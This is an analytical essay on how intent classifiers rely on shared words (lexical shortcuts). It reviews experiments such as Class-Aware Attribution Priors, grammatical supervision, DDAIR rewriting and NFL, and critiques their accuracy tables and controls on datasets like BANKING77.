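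Some evidence does suggest that language models match words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have done this when it chose atm_support for "Are there ATM fees?", the example mentioned earlier. Ganesh and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Park and other researchers, in which a language model refined the intent names while the classifier had ten labelled examples. This raised accuracy by up to 5.2 points on the Powerplay11 chatbot. The result shows that names matter, but a clearer name helps both a model that understands it and one that only matches words.

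Replacing the names with arbitrary codes would separate the two better. A prompt could define intent A as "the customer is still waiting for a card" and intent B as "the customer wants to know how long a card takes". A model that only matched words in the original names should then lose accuracy. Researchers would also have to vary the wording of the definitions, because the model could match words in the definitions too.

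The same problem can occur when a language model selects a tool, because it chooses from a list of names and descriptions. A request to "check whether the alarm is set" shares more words with a tool called set_alarm than with one called list_alarms, but choosing set_alarm would change an alarm the user only asked about. Lee's word-matching search, described earlier, often chose an action when none was right. It was not a language model, so its errors don't show how often language models choose tools by their names.

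### Maths problems disguised as coding requests

A more direct test adds words from the wrong category and compares prompted models with trained classifiers. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* does this with three broad categories: general text, mathematics and code. GPT-4o rewrote 500 maths problems to resemble coding requests, with instructions to preserve every mathematical fact and the answer. There were three levels of disguise:

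- The easy version keeps most of the original wording, names a programming language and adds two to five terms such as "function" and "return".
- The medium version starts with the first line of a Python function and then describes the problem in prose.
- The hard version presents the problem as a bug report about a faulty function.

Most of the classifiers in the table use the internal values that the language model Qwen3-32B computes when it reads a prompt. Two of them have no trained layer and compare these values with those of labelled examples, one using the average values and the other only their overall size. Two more train a small neural network, one on the average values and the other on the last token's values. All four use the same labelled examples, so the first two are "training-free" only in the sense that they don't adjust any weights. RoBERTa was fine-tuned, and the GPT-5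 models classified the problems from a prompt. The last column gives accuracy on HumanEval, a set of genuine coding tasks.

| Classifier | Undisguised maths | Easy | Medium | Hard | Genuine coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | – | 98% | 98% | 64% | – |
| GPT-5 Nano, prompted | – | 93% | 64% | 34% | – |
| Comparison of size | 97.9% | 92.3% | 80.7% | 0.0% | 24.6% |
| Comparison of averages | 96.8% | 64.9% | 30.3% | 0.0% | 98.2% |
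| Network trained on averages | 86.9% | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Network trained on last token | 96.8% | 61.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 100.0% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 42.3% | 10.6% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The easy version is the most revealing because it adds only a few coding terms and lightly changes the framing, yet it lowered the accuracy of the network trained on averages from 86.9% to 11.7%. The paper attributes the drop to coding vocabulary, which pushed the problems across the boundary the network had learned. This is essentially a lexical shortcut, since "function" and "return" are typical of code but don't turn a maths problem into a programming task.

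The paper concludes that training-free methods are generally more robust, but its most impressive example is misleading. The comparison of size kept 80.7% of the medium problems in the maths category, but it recognised only 24.6% of the genuine coding tasks, which, like the disguised problems, consist of the start of a function and a description in words. The method apparently resists the disguise because it doesn't recognise this format as code. The comparison of averages is better evidence, because it recognised 98.2% of the genuine tasks and still did better than both trained networks on the easy and medium problems.

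Even this advantage doesn't hold for every model. With the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the network trained on the last token solved 95.7% of the easy problems and 86.8% of the medium ones, more than either training-free method. Results for the trained networks also varied widely between runs, sometimes by more than 30 points.

GPT-5's high scores show that most of the disguised problems were still recognisable as maths. GPT-5 is also far more capable than Qwen3-32B, so the scores don't show that it did well because it was given no labelled examples. Prompting Qwen3-32B to classify the disguised problems would have been a fairer comparison, but the paper doesn't report that result. It's also debatable whether the hard problems should count as maths when they are written as bug reports about a function. A system that sends requests to specialised models might do well to treat them as code.

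These categories are much coarser than banking intents, and the results are more informative about obvious changes of vocabulary than about words shared by closely related intents. The keyword-edited banking requests discussed earlier are closer to the case of shared words, despite the doubts about their labels.

A second task in the same paper has more closely related categories, the seven subfields of a collection of competition maths problems. Labelled data helped considerably on this task. The network trained on Qwen3-32B's average values got 78.7% right, averaged over the subfields, compared with 60.9% for Qwen3-32B when only prompted. The prompted model was better at recognising geometry (91.9% against 89.0%) and counting and probability (86.6% against 77.8%), but much worse at recognising intermediate algebra (35.8% against 84.1%) and prealgebra (20.0% against 57.9%).

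The names probably explain much of this pattern. "Geometry" describes what a problem is about, while "prealgebra" and "intermediate algebra" are levels in the American school curriculum, and the boundaries between levels are largely conventional. Even a model that understands the problem well can't reliably infer those boundaries from the names. Labelled examples can teach it the boundaries, along with any words that happen to be more common at one level.

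## Training experiments that change which words a classifier uses

If relying on shared words causes errors between close intents, training a classifier to rely on distinguishing words should reduce those errors. However, new training usually changes other things too, so accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

The most relevant experiment comes from *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training*, the source of the claim about spurious token co-occurrence. It trains RoBERTa both to choose the right intent and to give high attribution scores to the words that a larger language model treats as important.

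### Class-Aware Attribution Prior

The method for finding those words is called Class-Aware Attribution Prior, or CAP. A prior here is a set of target scores, one per word, fixed before training starts. CAP processes each training request in four steps:

1. It puts the request into a prompt with instructions and the full list of intents.
2. It makes 100 versions of the request, each with some words hidden at random. In a 12-word request, it hides at most seven.
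3. For each version, it records the probability p that Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, gives to the right intent, and converts this to z = −1/ln p.
4. It finds one score per word so that the scores of the visible words add up to roughly z.

The last step is a ridge regression, which is a least-squares fit with a penalty on large scores:

α = argmin { Σᵢ (zᵢ − α · mᵢ)² + λ‖α‖² }

Here α is the list of word scores, mᵢ has a 1 for each visible word in version i and a 0 for each hidden one, and λ is 0.1. Setting the derivative to zero gives the linear system (MᵀM + λI)α = Mᵀz, where row i of M is mᵢ. A computer can solve this almost instantly.

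The main difference from LIME is that Llama receives the list of intents. Without the list, the word "alarm" may be enough to make the name query_alarm probable. The list lets Llama compare query_alarm with set_alarm, which fits "alarm" just as well.

The example below illustrates the regression with the three-word request "Card hasn't arrived" and the invented probabilities used for it earlier. When "arrived" is the only visible word, card_delivery_estimate and card_arrival are equally probable.

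| Visible words | Probability of card_arrival | z |
|---|---|---|
| card | 4% | 0.31 |
| hasn't | 4% | 0.31 |
| arrived | 34% | 0.93 |
| card hasn't | 10% | 0.43 |
| card arrived | 46% | 1.29 |
| hasn't arrived | 70% | 2.80 |

If CAP uses each version once, the scores are −0.02 for "card", 0.70 for "hasn't" and 1.40 for "arrived". "Card" no longer contributes, but "arrived" still scores twice as high as "hasn't", the word that separates the two intents. This is because the regression explains the probability of the right intent, and "arrived" raises that probability by ruling out the other 75. A method that compared card_arrival directly with its closest rival, like that of Jacovi and colleagues, would rank "hasn't" first. Listing the intents in the prompt makes rivals compete for probability, but it doesn't guarantee that distinguishing words score highest.

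The conversion to z also has the side effect of making the fit depend mostly on the versions for which Llama is nearly certain, because a probability of 50% becomes 1.4, 90% becomes 9.5 and 99% becomes 99.5. The paper takes the logarithm because the probability of a long intent name can be tiny, but the reciprocal stretches the top of the scale.

RoBERTa then trains on the sum of two losses:

L = L_ce + β‖aᵖ − aˢ‖²

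L_ce is the cross-entropy loss, aᵖ holds the target scores, and aˢ holds RoBERTa's own scores from integrated gradients. Both sets of scores are rescaled to be comparable, and β is 1. If the rescaled targets for the three words are 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and RoBERTa's own scores are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the second loss is about 0.08. If RoBERTa gives card_arrival a probability of 91%, the cross-entropy is 0.09, so the two losses contribute about equally to the total for this request. Training lowers the total partly by shifting weight from "arrived" to "hasn't".

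The hybrid version combines three sets of targets by taking their average or maximum for each word. The first two come from CAP and LIME, both using Llama, and the third comes from integrated gradients on a RoBERTa classifier that has already had ordinary training.

### Results on ordinary and edited requests

The table shows accuracy on BANKING77 for each kind of target. The edited requests are the adversarial test set described earlier, in which GPT-4o added or swapped keywords. These edits may have changed the intent of some requests.

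| Target scores | All data, ordinary | All data, edited | 5 examples, ordinary | 5 examples, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.63% | 70.29% | 74.04% | 53.82% |
| Integrated gradients | 93.02% | 77.91% | 79.09% | 56.57% |
| LIME | 92.82% | 75.85% | 78.50% | 56.96% |
| CAP | 93.41% | 78.20% | 78.83% | 57.24% |
| Hybrid | 93.51% | 84.97% | 78.63% | 58.05% |

When trained on all the data, the hybrid cuts the error rate on edited requests from 29.7% to 15.0%. On ordinary requests, it removes only about 27 of 227 errors, or 12%.

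With five examples per intent, the pattern is completely different. Accuracy rises by 4.6 points on ordinary requests and 4.2 on edited ones, so the edits do as much damage after the new training as before:

| Dataset | Training examples | Fall caused by edits, ordinary training | Fall caused by edits, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | all | 22.3 points | 8.5 points |
| BANKING77 | 5 per intent | 20.2 points | 20.6 points |
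| HWU64 | 5 per intent | 13.2 points | 8.5 points |
| CLINC150 | 5 per intent | 16.3 points | 15.0 points |

With five examples per intent, the second loss uses only 385 requests, compared with about 10,000 in the full training set. That may be too few for RoBERTa to learn to ignore stray keywords in general. But its ordinary errors still fell by about 140, so the second loss must help in some way other than protecting against these edits.

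### How many ordinary errors could come from shortcuts

With the full training data, the hybrid training removed 62% of the additional errors caused by the edits (13.8 of 22.3 points). If it also removed 62% of the shortcut errors on ordinary requests, and had no effect on the other errors there, its 27 corrections give a rough estimate that shortcuts caused about 44 of RoBERTa's 227 errors, or roughly a fifth.

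The true number could be smaller. If the edits changed the intent of some requests, no training could make the classifier choose the old label for those requests for the right reasons. The hybrid would then have removed more than 62% of the avoidable errors. With 5 points of unavoidable errors, for example, the estimate falls to 34. Part of the ordinary gain may also come from the unexplained benefit seen with five examples, which would lower the estimate further.

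It could also be larger, because the edited requests mostly miss accidental associations, such as "please" with card_arrival, and so the estimate misses them too. Shortcuts also produce correct predictions. If "please" goes with card_arrival in most ordinary test requests, a classifier that stops relying on it will correct some errors and make some new ones. The 27 is the number of corrected errors minus the number of new ones, and the paper doesn't report the two numbers separately.

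It also reports no repeated training runs for these comparisons, and a change of 0.9 points on 3,080 requests could partly be due to chance. On HWU64, changing only how targets are combined, from the average to the maximum, raised the hybrid's five-shot accuracy from 77.4% to 79.1%. The estimate of a fifth is therefore uncertain, though these assumptions would have to be far off for shortcuts of this kind to cause most ordinary mistakes.

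In the five-shot test on BANKING77, *Hybrid Attribution Priors* sorts the corrected errors by the keyword overlap between the right intent and the one RoBERTa had wrongly chosen. Many of the corrections are at the higher levels of overlap, but so were most of the original errors, so a method that corrected errors at random would show the same pattern. The share of errors corrected at each level, along with the new errors, would better show whether the improvement is linked to shared keywords.

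### Whether the choice of words matters

Training with integrated gradients as the only source of targets serves as a control. RoBERTa learns to match the scores of an earlier RoBERTa trained on the same data, so the targets contain no outside knowledge about which words distinguish close intents. If the first classifier relied on "please", the second learns to rely on it too. Yet this training produced 7.6 points of the hybrid's 14.7-point gain on edited requests, and the best ordinary accuracy of any method with five examples.

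CAP alone was only 0.3 points better on edited requests with all the data, and it was also barely better than LIME with five examples. According to the paper, LIME's focus on shared words may amplify confusion between close intents, but LIME raised ordinary accuracy by 4.5 points. An average could hide more confusion within a few pairs of intents, but the results give little support to the idea that the training works because of distinguishing words.

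The hybrid's lead with all the data is harder to dismiss. It scored almost 7 points higher than any single source on edited requests, and combining three imperfect lists of important words may well work better than using one. However, CAP also supplied the keywords for the edits, which could favour classifiers trained on CAP's scores.

A similar approach in another field failed a stricter control. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, studied systems that answer questions about images. Such systems can guess from the question alone, for example by learning the most common answer to each type of question. Guessing works badly on the test set, where the common answers differ from those in the training set. Two training methods, HINT and SCR, were supposed to prevent guessing by making the system attend to the parts of the image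 that people considered relevant. For the control, Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with irrelevant and random parts instead.

| Parts of the image used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |

The choice of image parts made no difference. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra loss helped by making the system fit the training data less closely. A simple penalty on every answer worked about as well. In a dataset where the common answers stayed the same, the methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. CAP and its hybrid slightly raised ordinary accuracy, so the same explanation may not apply to them. Training RoBERTa on random or shuffled word scores would show whether it does, but *Hybrid Attribution Priors* doesn't include this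 test.

Better attribution scores don't prove that a classifier uses different words, either. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) trained sentiment classifiers to direct their attention to target words. Attention is the part of the network that controls how much each position draws on the others. Agreement with the targets rose from 35.6 to 78.6 out of 100 when measured by attention, but went from 50.7 to 50.6 when measured by multiplying each input by its gradient. A classifier can apparently improve on the measure used in training without changing much else.

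The evidence for a change in RoBERTa is stronger because the paper also tested the effect of removing words. With all the data, removing the highest-ranked words lowered confidence by 68% after hybrid training and 57% after ordinary training. Keeping only those words lowered it by 24% and 36%, respectively. RoBERTa therefore depended more on a few words after hybrid training. This is an improvement if those words distinguish the intents, but a classifier that relies more heavily on "arrived" could produce the same results.

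Training models to attend to words marked by people has also produced mixed results. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested this with four types of language model on 14 versions of classification tasks. On average over three runs, it improved BERT on 6 of the 14 versions and the other models on 6 to 8. When BERT was trained to recognise arguments, its F1 score rose by 14% on new topics and 1% on familiar ones. The larger gain on unfamiliar text resembles CAP's results with all the data, but the newer ModernBERT showed no consistent gain even on familiar topics.

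### Supervision from the main verb and its object

*Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* uses grammar to select the important words, so it doesn't need a large language model or people to mark them. A parser finds the main predicate, usually the main verb, and the words that depend on it, such as its subject and object. The method marks these words and any nouns that form compounds with them, then removes stop words. The extra loss pulls the classifier's integrated-gradients scores towards 1 for marked words and 0 for all others.

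Three linguistics specialists checked the marks by choosing an intent from the marked words alone. On a sample of ATIS flight enquiries, they were right 96.3% of the time. In the training experiment, the gains depended heavily on the classifier and the dataset:

| Classifier | ATIS, ordinary | ATIS, with marked words | SNIPS, ordinary | SNIPS, with marked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 82.3% | 86.2% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
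| LSTM | 93.2% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| GPT-2 | 88.5% | 91.6% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| BERT | 97.2% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| RoBERTa | 97.6% | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.6% |

BERT's gain on ATIS amounts to three or four requests. One of the corrected errors looks like a lexical shortcut. BERT first classified a request asking how many types of aircraft there are at the Charlotte airport under the airport intent, which has more training examples than the aircraft intent. After training on the marked words, it classified the request correctly. Overall, though, even with direct supervision, the overlap between BERT's five highest-scoring words and the marked words rose only from an F1 score of 0.315 to 0.346.

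Using grammar to choose the marked words works well for alarm requests, where the verb distinguishes setting from deleting, but it would work badly for the two card intents. The method would mark "card" and "arrived" in "My card hasn't arrived", and "card" and "arrive" in "When will my card arrive?". Training would then push the scores of "hasn't" and "when" towards zero. Supervision meant to focus the classifier on meaning would therefore make it ignore the words that distinguish the intents. Experiments on BANKING77 could show how often this happens, but the paper tested only ATIS and SNIPS and used no adversarial requests.

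### Rewriting ambiguous training examples

Changing a classifier's training data can also change which words it uses. *How DDAIR you?* does this in a few-shot setting, where a language model writes extra requests for each intent and some of them resemble a different intent. The method, DDAIR, averages the embeddings of the few real examples for each intent. A generated request counts as ambiguous if the nearest average belongs to another intent. The language model is then given the name of that other intent and rewrites the request to remove the ambiguity. DDAIR repeats this up to three times.

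For example, the request "What places accept payments with my banking card?" was generated for card_acceptance, but its embedding was closer to the intent about supported cards and currencies. The embedding of the rewritten version, "Where can I use this banking card for payments?", was closest to card_acceptance.

The table shows macro F1 scores on BANKING77 for BERT trained on the real examples plus ten requests per intent that Llama 3 wrote. Each score is an average of 15 runs.

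| Treatment of ambiguous requests | 2 real examples | 5 real examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 59.3 | 72.1 |
| Delete them | 52.9 | 70.4 |
| Rewrite them up to three times | 60.6 | 72.7 |

Rewriting helped slightly, and deleting clearly hurt. Deleting leaves fewer training requests, and some intents lose more than others. Deleting often worked best on a different dataset, which has only eight broad intents from conversations with a hospital robot. With five real examples and requests written by Mistral, deleting raised the score from 75.7 to as much as 81.3.

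It isn't clear that DDAIR's rewriting reduces lexical shortcuts. One bill_due request, "What is the due date for my next bank account payment?", was closest to the average for payday. After two rewrites, it ended in "bank account bill payment". Adding "bill" makes the intent clearer, but it also strengthens the association between "bill" and bill_due, which could mislead a classifier when someone asks how much a bill is. DDAIR may teach the classifier cleaner keywords rather than how to use context, and ordinary test scores can't distinguish between the two.

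### Removing shortcuts in other text tasks

Some methods try to remove shortcuts directly, but their results come from tasks with fewer and more distinct labels than fine-grained intent classification. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) look for shortcuts in three steps. They first list the words with the highest attention scores, then keep those that matter much more in one dataset than in another. Finally, they replace each remaining word with synonyms and treat it as a suspected shortcut if accuracy changes.

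On film reviews, people agreed that 32% of the top 50 suspected shortcuts were irrelevant to the sentiment, compared with 2% after the first step alone. On reviews of kitchen products, the figure was 100%. Wang and colleagues then hid the confirmed shortcuts during training. A classifier trained on kitchen reviews improved from 71.5% to 72.8% on film reviews, but most other transfers between datasets changed by less than half a point.

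Hiding words can also remove useful evidence. In a test with biographies of surgeons and physicians, hiding shortcuts such as "she" and "Mr" during training reduced the difference in accuracy between men and women from 5.5 to 0.9 percentage points. But accuracy fell for both groups, from 99.5% to 92.4% for women and slightly for men. Hiding "card" or "arrive" in banking requests would probably harm accuracy more.

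*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) introduced *Don't forget your language* (NFL), a training method that doesn't need a list of shortcuts, after examining how fine-tuning changes word embeddings. The experiment used Amazon reviews selected so that "book" went with praise and "movie" with criticism. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "disappointing" and "flawed", so the classifier treated "movie" almost as a negative word.

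NFL limits how far fine-tuning can change the encoder. The table shows accuracy on reviews that follow the planted pattern and on a difficult set where the pattern does not hold.

| Training method | Pattern holds | Difficult set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Encoder frozen | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Penalty on changes to word embeddings | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| Penalty on changes to the encoder's weights | 95.3% | 91.3% |
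| Encoder frozen, with trainable prompts | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on data without the pattern | 94.8% | 95.6% |

These gains are much more convincing than the small ones from hiding words, although the planted pattern was unusually strong. For close intents, NFL may prevent some changes that are necessary. A general-purpose encoder may place "Why hasn't my card arrived?" and "When will my card arrive?" close together, and fine-tuning has to separate them. NFL may reduce ordinary accuracy only slightly, since a simple layer on fixed embeddings came close to a fine-tuned DeBERTa in Rafe and Das's test on BANKING77. It is not known whether a penalty on the weights would also protect against edited keywords.

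*UNMASK* first checks whether a suspect pattern is a shortcut before trying to reduce the classifier's reliance on it. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the label, and the pattern counts as a shortcut only if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the right label. On film reviews, none of the 13 sentiment-related patterns tested counted as shortcuts, and training against the full set of suspect patterns left accuracy on IMDB almost unchanged.

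BERT treated words shared by two sentences as a sign that one followed from the other. The most effective training method raised accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test set in which such clues are misleading, while accuracy on ordinary examples changed by no more than 1.2 points. CAP's result with all the data was similar. A shortcut can cause many errors on a test designed to expose it but few on ordinary examples, where it usually leads to the right answer.

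Grunenwald and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation, which divides the training data into groups and penalises a classifier for relying on clues whose connection to the label varies between groups. The method rejected several kinds of planted shortcut, but features with a real meaning required a carefully chosen penalty. For intents, the groups could be messages to human agents and messages to a chatbot. The classifier might then rely less on "please", but it might also rely less on "lost card" if customers used that phrase differently in the two settings.

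### Costs and missing comparisons

CAP requires a lot of computation before training begins. With 100 versions of each of BANKING77's 10,003 training requests, Llama has to process about a million prompts, each containing all 77 intent names, and LIME needs a separate set. Training is also slower, because integrated gradients require several gradient calculations per request. The finished classifier runs as fast as any other RoBERTa classifier, so a company with heavy traffic might accept the extra computation. DDAIR requires less computation than CAP. On BANKING77, its three rounds of rewriting required 32% more generation than writing the extra requests once.

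None of these experiments compares CAP, grammatical marking, DDAIR and NFL on the same intents. NFL would be a particularly useful comparison because it tests whether limiting how much the encoder changes is enough, without specifying which words matter. Another simple alternative is to add keyword-edited requests to the training data, with people checking their labels.

Wrong labels also complicate any method that explains the given label. When a question about delivery times is wrongly labelled card_arrival, CAP searches for the words that make card_arrival more probable and trains RoBERTa to rely on them. A cleaner experiment would first correct the labels for a few pairs of closely related intents. It would then train RoBERTa with CAP's scores, with the same scores shuffled among the words, and without scores, and count the errors fixed and introduced within each pair.
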